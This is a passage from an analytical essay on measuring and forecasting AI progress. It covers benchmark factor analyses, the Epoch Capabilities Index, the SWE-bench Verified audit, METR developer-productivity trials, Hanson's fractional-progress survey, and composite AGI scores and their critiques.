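The same thesis also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Adjusting for size, and for the way scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, produced two large factors that accounted for 41% and 36%. However, adjusting only for the flattening gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the adjustment for size doesn't seem to have broken up the dominant factor.

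An optimist can also argue against removing the effect of size. If larger models get better at nearly everything, developers can make progress on nearly everything by building them. That seems right about the next generation of models, but it doesn't help someone judge whether one company's surprising win means that its model is better all round than a rival of about the same size and age.

For that question, the general factor has to hold among models of the same period, which Krakauer checked. On four older benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models pulled ahead on problems that need long chains of steps, while other models kept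 up on recall.

The last figure comes from only four models, so the first dimension has to account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and random numbers would often give it more than half. Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The correlations may also have weakened because the best models all scored near the top of these old tests. When every model scores around 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly luck, so correlations weaken even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

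### One ability, or companies that train for everything?

Even a strong common factor in the benchmark scores of models of the same age could come either from one underlying ability or from companies training their models on a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI calls the first possibility the "deep" world and the second the "contingent" world, and points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

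Whether we live in the deep world or the contingent one matters a great deal for forecasting. In the deep world, skills that nobody trained for improve along with the rest, including the parts of human work that no benchmark covers. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain, so progress across the board continues only as long as they have funding.

In the second dimension of Epoch AI's data, models at one end are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised this pattern as Claude's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't also become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the second dimension barely stands out from noise.

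The factor studies also can't show how much training a model on one skill improves its other skills, because they compare finished models. Two skills can be correlated across models even if training one doesn't improve the other. Children who take piano lessons may speak better French than other children, but perhaps only because their parents pay for French lessons too. To find out whether the piano helps, someone would have to teach it to a child and test the child's French before and after. The same test for a model would be to train it on one skill and measure another before and after.

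In the data of Burnell and colleagues, models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). At best, this suggests that training can improve one skill while weakening another, since the data cover only 29 models, many of them from the same few families.

Unequal practice also complicates comparisons between models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that a model may outrank another because it has seen more tasks of that type, not because it is better at them. The paper proposes training every model on the task before comparing them. Epoch AI would like to test models on something unusual instead and see whether the scores follow the main dimension, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they don't know what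 would be unusual for them.

The general factor also leaves out the tests that no model can do. A correlation measures whether differences on one test go with differences on another, so a test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing. GPT-5 scores zero for storing new long-term memories. If its rivals do too, a table of model scores can have a general factor of 95% and still contain no information about whether models will gain that ability as they improve at the others. Sceptics who say that something essential is missing are usually talking about abilities of this kind, so a strong general factor doesn't rebut their claim.

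### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the idea of a general factor into a running measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work. Few models have taken all the tests, and an old model's 80% on an easy test would count for more than a new model's 40% on a hard one. The index therefore estimates how capable the models are and how hard the tests are at the same time. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $a_b$, the expected score is

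$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b\,(C_m-D_b)}} .$$

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an index value of 130 should then score 27%, and models at 140, 150 and 160 should score 50%, 73% and 88%. The calculation looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Tests that several generations of models have taken put old and new models on the same scale. If an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new one took tests 2 and 3, their scores on test 2 allow a comparison of the two models, and then of the difficulty of tests 1 and 3.

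Epoch AI's published scores are 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). According to its September 2026 analysis, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Points on the index have no meaning outside its scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those two. If the formula spaces the models correctly, Astra's lead over GPT-5 is a little smaller than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* doubts that anyone can know whether the spacing is right, and compares the index to IQ. An IQ increase from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, because the intervals come from the assumptions of the scale's designers.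 The order of the models on the index is more reliable than the distances between them, but claims that progress has sped up or slowed down depend on those distances.

The index also hides uneven progress by design. A model that improves a lot on one kind of task and not at all on the others gets a middling value, and so does a model that improves a little on everything. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks, which is high partly because the index is calculated from them. Correlations for individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, so some follow the index rather loosely.

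### Does a test measure what its name says?

None of this shows what each test measures (its construct validity). Psychologists study that partly by checking whether scores on tests said to measure the same ability correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on other tests.

Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four groups in advance, following a standard theory of human abilities. They put HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene, in the "fluid reasoning" group with two tests of arithmetic problems. HellaSwag's correlations with those two were 0.45 and 0.58, but its correlation with Winogrande, a test of ambiguous sentences that they had classed as reading, was 0.95. The four groups did not fit the data, and they ended up with the general factor plus one combined factor for knowledge and reading.

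Burnell and colleagues got similarly unexpected results. Scores on TruthfulQA, which they had labelled a test of knowledge, followed the same pattern as scores on the mathematics tests, and two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly related to the reasoning factor.

The category labels are still somewhat useful. Across about 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. That difference is modest, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found almost no difference across 56 benchmarks. A forecaster who reads that a model has improved at "reasoning" can probably conclude that it has improved on benchmarks generally, but can infer only a little about reasoning in particular.

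Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum holds an odd assortment of things under arbitrary headings, and its door marked "everything else" leads outside. They argued that benchmarks which claim to measure general ability resemble the museum, because any fixed set of items reflects somebody's choice of what to include. The strong correlations found since then weaken this objection somewhat. If scores rise together, the exact choice of items matters less, though only among items similar to those the benchmarks already include.

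Many announced leads of one model over another could also be luck. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared models.

A factor may mean something different in machines than it does in people. Psychologists take the human version seriously largely because it predicts outcomes beyond the tests, such as success at school and at work. They also spent decades making sure that their tests covered the relevant abilities, and *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI may need a different range of tests, just as children need different tests from adults. Ilić and Gignac spoke of general ability instead of general intelligence, and left open whether the models were showing intelligence or achievement, roughly the difference between a pupil who can work things out and one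 who has studied a great deal.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, shows that a score can mean something very different from what the test's name suggests. It contains 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and has to write a repair. Automatic tests then run the repaired program, and the model gets credit only if the program passes them all. The test is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI had professional programmers check the problems and discard the unfair ones.

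In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of its own test set and recommended that developers stop using the set to measure progress. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

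The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI picked out because models got them wrong, and faulty problems are concentrated there. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The best models scored about 80% at the time, so faulty tests could account for most of their remaining errors. A model that repairs every program correctly but chooses its own function names might stall somewhere in the eighties. One that remembers the original repair could go higher, so near the top of the scale a better score may indicate a better memory.

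Because of these flaws, sceptics were wrong to treat the last 20% as a list of things that models can't do. Optimists were also wrong to count every further point as progress in programming.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that SWE-bench Verified scores correlate strongly with scores on competition mathematics. A high correlation with other benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a test is sound, let alone that differences among the leading models are meaningful. When models range from weak to excellent, even a test with many bad items will put most of them in the right order.

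### Does better coding on tests mean more software?

Programming is the best place to compare benchmark scores with ordinary work, because projects keep detailed records of who changed what and when. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al.) describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

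The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing software faults, but these programmers did not repair faults any faster with AI.

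Part of the reason is probably that automatic tests check less than a colleague does. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 such tasks by itself. Its work passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to use, because it lacked things such as documentation, proper tests or tidy code. AI is also least likely to help experienced programmers working on their own projects, since they already know the code well. The trial doesn't show how the same tools affected beginners.

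The first trial is also old by the standards of the field. In February 2026 METR reported a second round with newer tools, in which the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less. METR thought these figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. A sceptic who still quotes the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools is relying on evidence that METR itself no longer treats as current.

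Studies of whole firms and projects show larger effects on the amount of code. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that merged code, meaning changes that a project has accepted, about doubled at one firm. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

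The gap between the first two numbers is about what one would expect if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it takes up a share $s$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part $g$ times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/g}.$$

A rise of 180% means that $g$ is 2.8. If $s$ is 36%, releases go up by 30%. The 36% is an illustration, not a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, but it is believable for a job that also involves deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' changes and talking to customers. As with the radiologists, a large improvement at one task led to a small improvement in the job overall.

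Optimists can answer that $s$ isn't fixed. If models also learn to review code and plan features, more of the work speeds up, and the same formula gives much larger gains. With $s$ at 90% and $g$ still at 2.8, output would rise by about 137%. It is hard to tell from benchmarks whether models are learning those other parts, because a benchmark needs answers that a program can check, and a program can't check what a customer wants. Downloads are the closest measure of what customers want in these studies. They may lag behind releases, or people may have no use for 30% more software.

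## What share of the path to human-level AI has been covered?

Benchmarks rank models fairly well, but a ranking doesn't show how far the best model is from human level. Some researchers have tried to estimate that distance by asking what share of the whole path AI has already covered. This share, called fractional progress, appeals to forecasters because it seems they can convert it into a date with a single division.

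### What Hanson's experts said

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI and took stock of the previous two decades. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the video-sentence pairs as true, which he considered good for such a hard problem.

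In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his own area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with as much experience roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other experts he met at talks and workshops the same question.

If a field covers a share $f$ of the distance in $t$ years and its speed never changes, the whole journey takes $t/f$ years, and the time left is

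$$T = \frac{t}{f} - t .$$

If researchers covered 5% of the path in twenty years, the whole path takes 400 years and 380 remain. If they covered 10%, it takes 200 years and 180 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries. The table shows some of the answers he collected and the estimates the formula gives for them.

| Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at the same speed |
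|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings (2013) | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level at the start | 0 |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Jeff Legault (2016) | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
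| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that follows every rule on a list, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Kautz agreed with Faltings that programs had matched people at this task two decades before Hanson asked. Experts in other subfields evidently didn't think this narrow success had brought them much closer to their own goals.

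Some answers don't fit a single percentage. Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He said search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, but deeper question answering still had a long way to go. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, left Norvig's percentage blank when it tabulated the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

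Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. This is sensible because people looking back can define a field by whatever went well. Someone who defines computer vision as labelling photographs will report much more progress than someone who includes everything researchers once hoped it would do.

However, Hanson surveyed only about 15 people he happened to meet. He asked them in conversation, so some may have known what he thought.

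### The same sum with other experts

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. It asked which area they had worked in longest, how many years they had worked in it, and what share of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's calculation to both sets of answers and counts the remaining years from 2020.

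| Group | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all 107 answers used | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 2012 answer that the previous twenty years had covered 5% of the path. At that rate the whole path would take 400 years, and subtracting those twenty years and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

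If AI had progressed at a constant speed, a researcher's length of service shouldn't affect the estimated date. Suppose instead that a field moved one mile a year for fifteen years, then four miles a year for five, and has 60 miles to go. A researcher who has been there all twenty years has seen it cover 35 of 95 miles, or 37%, and extrapolating from that gives another 34 years. A colleague who joined five years ago has seen it cover 20 of 80 miles, or 25%, which gives 15 years. The veteran reports more progress but gets a later date, although both describe the past correctly.

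Acceleration of this kind probably explains part of the gap, since 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overestimate how much recent progress matters. With only eight veterans in the survey, it is hard to separate the two explanations. Even if acceleration explains the whole gap, the newcomers' date is better only if progress continues at its recent speed.

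People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, while people who answered for a narrower area implied 44. This is another sign that the answers were rough. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level, each of its parts should have got there too, so the narrower areas should have the shorter median.

### Leaving out the finished subfields

The 2016 calculation excludes four answers that put progress at 100% or more, because AI Impacts wanted to know how long the unfinished areas would take. Excluding four answers out of 111 can't have moved the median much. On Hanson's list, whether constraint satisfaction is counted hardly matters either, because so many of the other experts said 5%. But excluding finished areas would distort a forecast more and more as AI improved.

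If six of ten subfields had reached human level and the other four had each covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, those four would need another 180 years at the same rate. A survey that left out the finished six would put human-level AI 180 years away, just as if none of them had finished. Including them would bring the median down to zero years. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, so by that measure it would already exist, even though machines would still be below human level in four of the ten subfields.

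Neither result is sensible, because the calculation depends on an assumption about how subfields combine. If human-level AI requires all of them, the date depends on the slowest, and Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of nearly 4,000 years. AI Impacts points out that a few fast subfields might be enough, or that some necessary subfields may not exist yet. An optimist who counts completed narrow successes and a sceptic who looks only at what is left can therefore get dates centuries apart from the same survey.

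### Grace's puzzle

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that AI researchers seemed to contradict themselves. They typically said thirty or forty years when asked directly in surveys when human-level AI would arrive, but their answers to Hanson about how far they had come implied that it would take centuries.

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, listed nine possible explanations for the gap. The one in her title comes from the psychology of planning. Someone who pictures the steps of fitting a new kitchen may expect it to take six weeks, while someone who remembers that the last three kitchens took four months will expect the same again. Psychologists call these the inside view and the outside view, and the outside view is often more accurate. On this explanation, researchers asked for dates tend to picture the remaining steps, while researchers asked about past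 progress look at the record. If this explained the gap, forecasters should trust the estimates of centuries, which come from past progress, more than the estimates of decades.

The 2016 survey offered a partial test because it asked the same group both kinds of question. Asked directly, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years, or by 2056. The answers about fractional progress also gave a median of 2056. This agreement makes it less likely that the type of question caused the earlier gap, and more likely that Hanson had asked unusually cautious people. But AI Impacts reports that other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results, so the exact match may be partly luck.

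Another of Grace's explanations is about what people mean by acceleration. A researcher may think of the share of the path covered as doubling at regular intervals. If the share is 5% today and doubles every ten years, it reaches 100% in about 43 years. This researcher could tell Hanson "5%", report no acceleration because the doubling time hadn't changed, and still expect human-level AI in that time. Hanson's calculation would give 380 years from the same answer.

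### What happened to language

Language processing is the clearest test of this calculation. The calculation put human-level language ability in 2093 based on Cardie's figure of 20% in 2013, and in 2196 based on Kautz's 10% in 2016. In the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 6 out of 10 for reading and writing in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 10 in 2025.

Those ten points cover recognising letters, understanding documents, writing clearly and using English correctly, but not everything that language researchers hoped for in the 1990s. The same assessment gave GPT-5 none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, so Norvig's "deeper question answering" arguably wasn't finished. But even if GPT-5 covered only half of the distance that Cardie thought was left, the calculation is wrong, because it gives forty years for progress that took twelve.

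The assumption of constant speed clearly proved wrong. Kautz had already noticed faster progress in the five years before he answered, and then language models arrived. Assuming that the recent speed will continue would be just as risky. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that improving AI takes exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers, and that this growth will probably hit bottlenecks around 2030. If so, either researchers will reach AGI at about that time or progress will slow considerably.

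The subfields of AI didn't stay separate either. An expert who knew only the state of machine translation in 2013 could not have foreseen that a method for predicting text would improve translation, summarising, question answering and programming all at once.

The sum also assumes that Hanson's experts knew how far away the goal was. They knew what their fields had achieved, but nobody knew how much work a full solution would take, just as a detective three weeks into a case can't say what share of it she has solved. So "5%" may have meant little more than "we are nowhere near".

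Judging the whole survey by language would be unfair, because I chose that field in hindsight as one that went well, and Hanson tried to avoid that bias. Robotic grasping may have moved far more slowly. But language shows how large the error can be. If we take GPT-5's ten points at face value, the calculation overestimated the remaining time by a factor of about 7 for Cardie's answer and 20 for Kautz's.

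### Measuring the distance: the AGI Score

Instead of asking experts how far AI has come, researchers can define the goal in detail and test systems against it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in October 2025. They chose ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among smaller tasks. GPT-5 got 57% of the total, which they call the AGI Score.

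| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
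| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where the assessed version of GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't handle pictures or sound. GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 in three abilities (storing memories, retrieving them, and speed). Those three account for 23 of the 43 missing points, so more than half of the remaining gap is in abilities that showed no progress on this measure.

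The test for storing memories includes remembering a person the user introduced yesterday and the ending of a novel draft from an earlier session. GPT-5 could use a long document throughout one conversation, but it started the next one with no memory of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call using long inputs in place of stored memories a "contortion", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. They think it fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

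The ten abilities look less arbitrary than most lists of benchmarks because the theory behind them is older than the debate about AI. Aguilera Briones sees this as a strength of the score, since nobody can quietly drop an ability once a system turns out to be bad at it. But he distinguishes the theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them.

Those decisions affect the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a standard list of 16 broad human ones, which includes smell, touch and physical coordination. It also notes that an older form of the theory treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

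They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading", and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities beside it. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but can't store new memories, and so would function like a person with amnesia.

A score of 100% means mastery of everything tested, which is more than most people with a degree could manage. If a typical graduate would score 85% (an invented figure, since no human average was reported), GPT-5 would be 28 points behind that graduate, compared with 43 points behind a perfect score.

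### Does a zero cancel everything else?

The AGI Score adds up points, so a system can make up for a missing ability by being good at others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that in general intelligence a serious weakness in one ability holds back the rest. For example, a solicitor who forgot every conversation overnight would do the job badly, however much law they knew.

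He therefore uses averages that punish uneven scores. Take a system with 90 for one ability and 10 for another. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 50. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 30. The harmonic mean, which divides 2 by the sum of 1/90 and 1/10, is 18. All three belong to one family,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

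where $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ give weak scores more influence. Since it isn't obvious which value is right, Fourati calculates the result for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages them all. I will call this the integrated measure.

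He worked from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, which apparently included one more point for working memory. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean, 16 on the geometric mean, 0 on the harmonic mean and 24 on the integrated measure. GPT-4 scores 7 on the integrated measure.

The drop from 58 to 16 looks like a discovery about GPT-5, but most of it comes from a technical choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If $x$ is the number that stands in for GPT-5's zero in storing memories, and each ability has a score out of 100, the geometric mean is

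$$\sqrt[10]{90\cdot100\cdot100\cdot70\cdot50\cdot x\cdot40\cdot40\cdot60\cdot30}\,.$$

The published geometric mean of 16 corresponds to an $x$ of 0.0001, but nobody measured GPT-5's memory to a ten-thousandth of a point. If $x$ is one point, the geometric mean is 39. (The paper gives the floor as one millionth and says that scores run from 0 to 100, which would make the result about 10. The result is 16 only if the millionth applies to scores between 0 and 1.)

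| Way of combining the ten scores | Published result for GPT-5 | Result if the lowest possible score is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58 | 58 |
| Integrated measure | 24 | 36 |
| Geometric mean | 16 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 |

One point out of 100 for a single ability is too little for any user to notice, but it more than doubles the geometric mean. Raising that ability from 1 to 30 would then add only about 16 more points to the mean. Anyone who followed this measure over several years might see almost nothing and then an enormous jump, when a system that had remembered nothing had only begun to remember a tiny amount.

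Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, and concludes from the results that even 24% is probably too generous. GPT-4 gets full marks for four kinds of general knowledge and none for culture, so its knowledge score falls from 80% to 6%. But dividing abilities more finely will produce more zeros for almost anyone. A person with perfect marks in four of the five hearing tasks and no sense of rhythm would also score 6% for hearing.

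Fourati also supports GPT-5's 24% by pointing out that its results on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% for one version and about 10% for another, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 also had benchmark scores far above 58% that he could have chosen. The comparison has also dated quickly. In 2026 even Inkling 2 Small, which did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

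The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% when Fourati applied the integrated measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, but none of them tests whether a model remembers things from one week to the next. He warns that no percentage is a good measure of progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

I think his basic objection is still right. A system with no memory is much less than 57% of the way to replacing a person in work that needs memory every day, and adding up points hides this. The missing memory hardly matters for writing a single letter. How far one ability can make up for another depends on the kind of work, which a formula can't determine in advance but someone could investigate by giving systems jobs that last for weeks.

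### A profile without a total

A Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of averaging. It also lists ten abilities, but not the same ten. Its list includes attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. It omits speed, which the researchers suggest measuring separately.

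One proposal is to give AI systems and a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same private tests, under the same conditions and with the same tools. A system's score for each of ten abilities is the percentage of the sample it beats, and the ten scores are reported separately. A system below the median in any ability would probably struggle with some ordinary work. One above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each ability, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match nearly everyone.

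This is a better definition of the goal than 100% on a test that most people would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues see search tools and long inputs as ways to hide a weakness, but Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that allowing tools can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers it.

Percentiles are no easier to convert into years. Suppose that nearly all adults score between 93 and 99 on a counting test. A system that improves from 20 to 90 still ranks below nearly all adults, but another six points may move it past half of the sample. A forecaster who tracked only the percentile would see years of failure followed by sudden success.

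The framework is still a plan. The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems and reports that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social understanding.

### Can a percentage become a date?

The best evidence for a forecast would be a series of scores on one unchanging scale, but the series so far is short. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper on human-AI coevolution used those old figures. GPT-6 Astra would probably score higher than GPT-5, but its famous game results might add little to its score because they mainly concern reasoning about new problems, where GPT-5 was only three points short of the maximum.

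Two scores are consistent with more than one trend, so the table extrapolates in different ways from the scores of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

| What continues | When the score reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| The total grows by the same proportion each year | March 2027 |
| The total gains the same number of points each year | August 2028 |
| The total follows an S-shaped curve, slowing near the top | August 2030 |
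| Fourati's integrated measure gains the same number of points each year | August 2035 |
| Each ability gains points at its own past rate | Never: the total stops at 77% |

Every row uses the same two models. The last row gives "never" because the three abilities that didn't improve would stay where they are. That result is no more believable than the others, but it makes clear that the earlier dates depend on somebody solving problems on which the scores show no sign of progress.

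In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through the points that AI is still missing on the AGI Score, which Khoja co-authored, and ask what kind of advance each ability would take. They expect ordinary research and engineering to deal with most of them. For vision, they cite a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9%. In another test, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions, but Anthropic's models did this much less often, which suggests that the problem is manageable.

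Storing memories is the exception. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, though not a complete change of method. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures.

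This method is more reasonable than extrapolating from two totals, because it allows for some points being harder than others. But Khoja's forecast depends mostly on his opinion that continual learning is one ordinary breakthrough away, and very little on the 57%. Someone who thinks continual learning needs a new kind of system could accept every score in the table and still expect a wait of decades.

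A very low percentage can be just as misleading as a high one. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from early 2025. The organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026), which is why the first scores were low, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% before the end of the year.

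The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026 was 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 that spring. Even if that gain had taken only a month, Hanson's linear extrapolation would have put a perfect score nearly 140 years away. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

A builder who has finished 60% of a house can usually say when it will be done, because builders have finished many similar houses and know which stages are slow. Forecasters have similar records for single benchmarks, dozens of which have gone from low scores to nearly perfect ones. Those records are a better guide to progress on the next benchmark than assuming a constant speed. For human-level AI, forecasters have no finished example, so they can't tell whether the last 43 points will resemble the previous 30.

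## Why do forecasters still disagree after seeing the same results?

Forecasters still have to decide how much each new result should change their minds. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A wet umbrella in the hall is strong evidence of rain because it is much more probable on a rainy day than on a dry one. A coat in January is weak evidence because people wear coats then whether or not it rains.

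For a hypothesis $H$ and a result $D$, the rule for changing one's mind is

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} .$$

The last fraction is the odds before the result, and the middle one is the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a result with a ratio of 3 ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. A result with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however impressive it is.

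The same result can lead reasonable people to opposite conclusions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) give one example in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in a common room. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she reasonably concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he reasonably concludes that Jones is.

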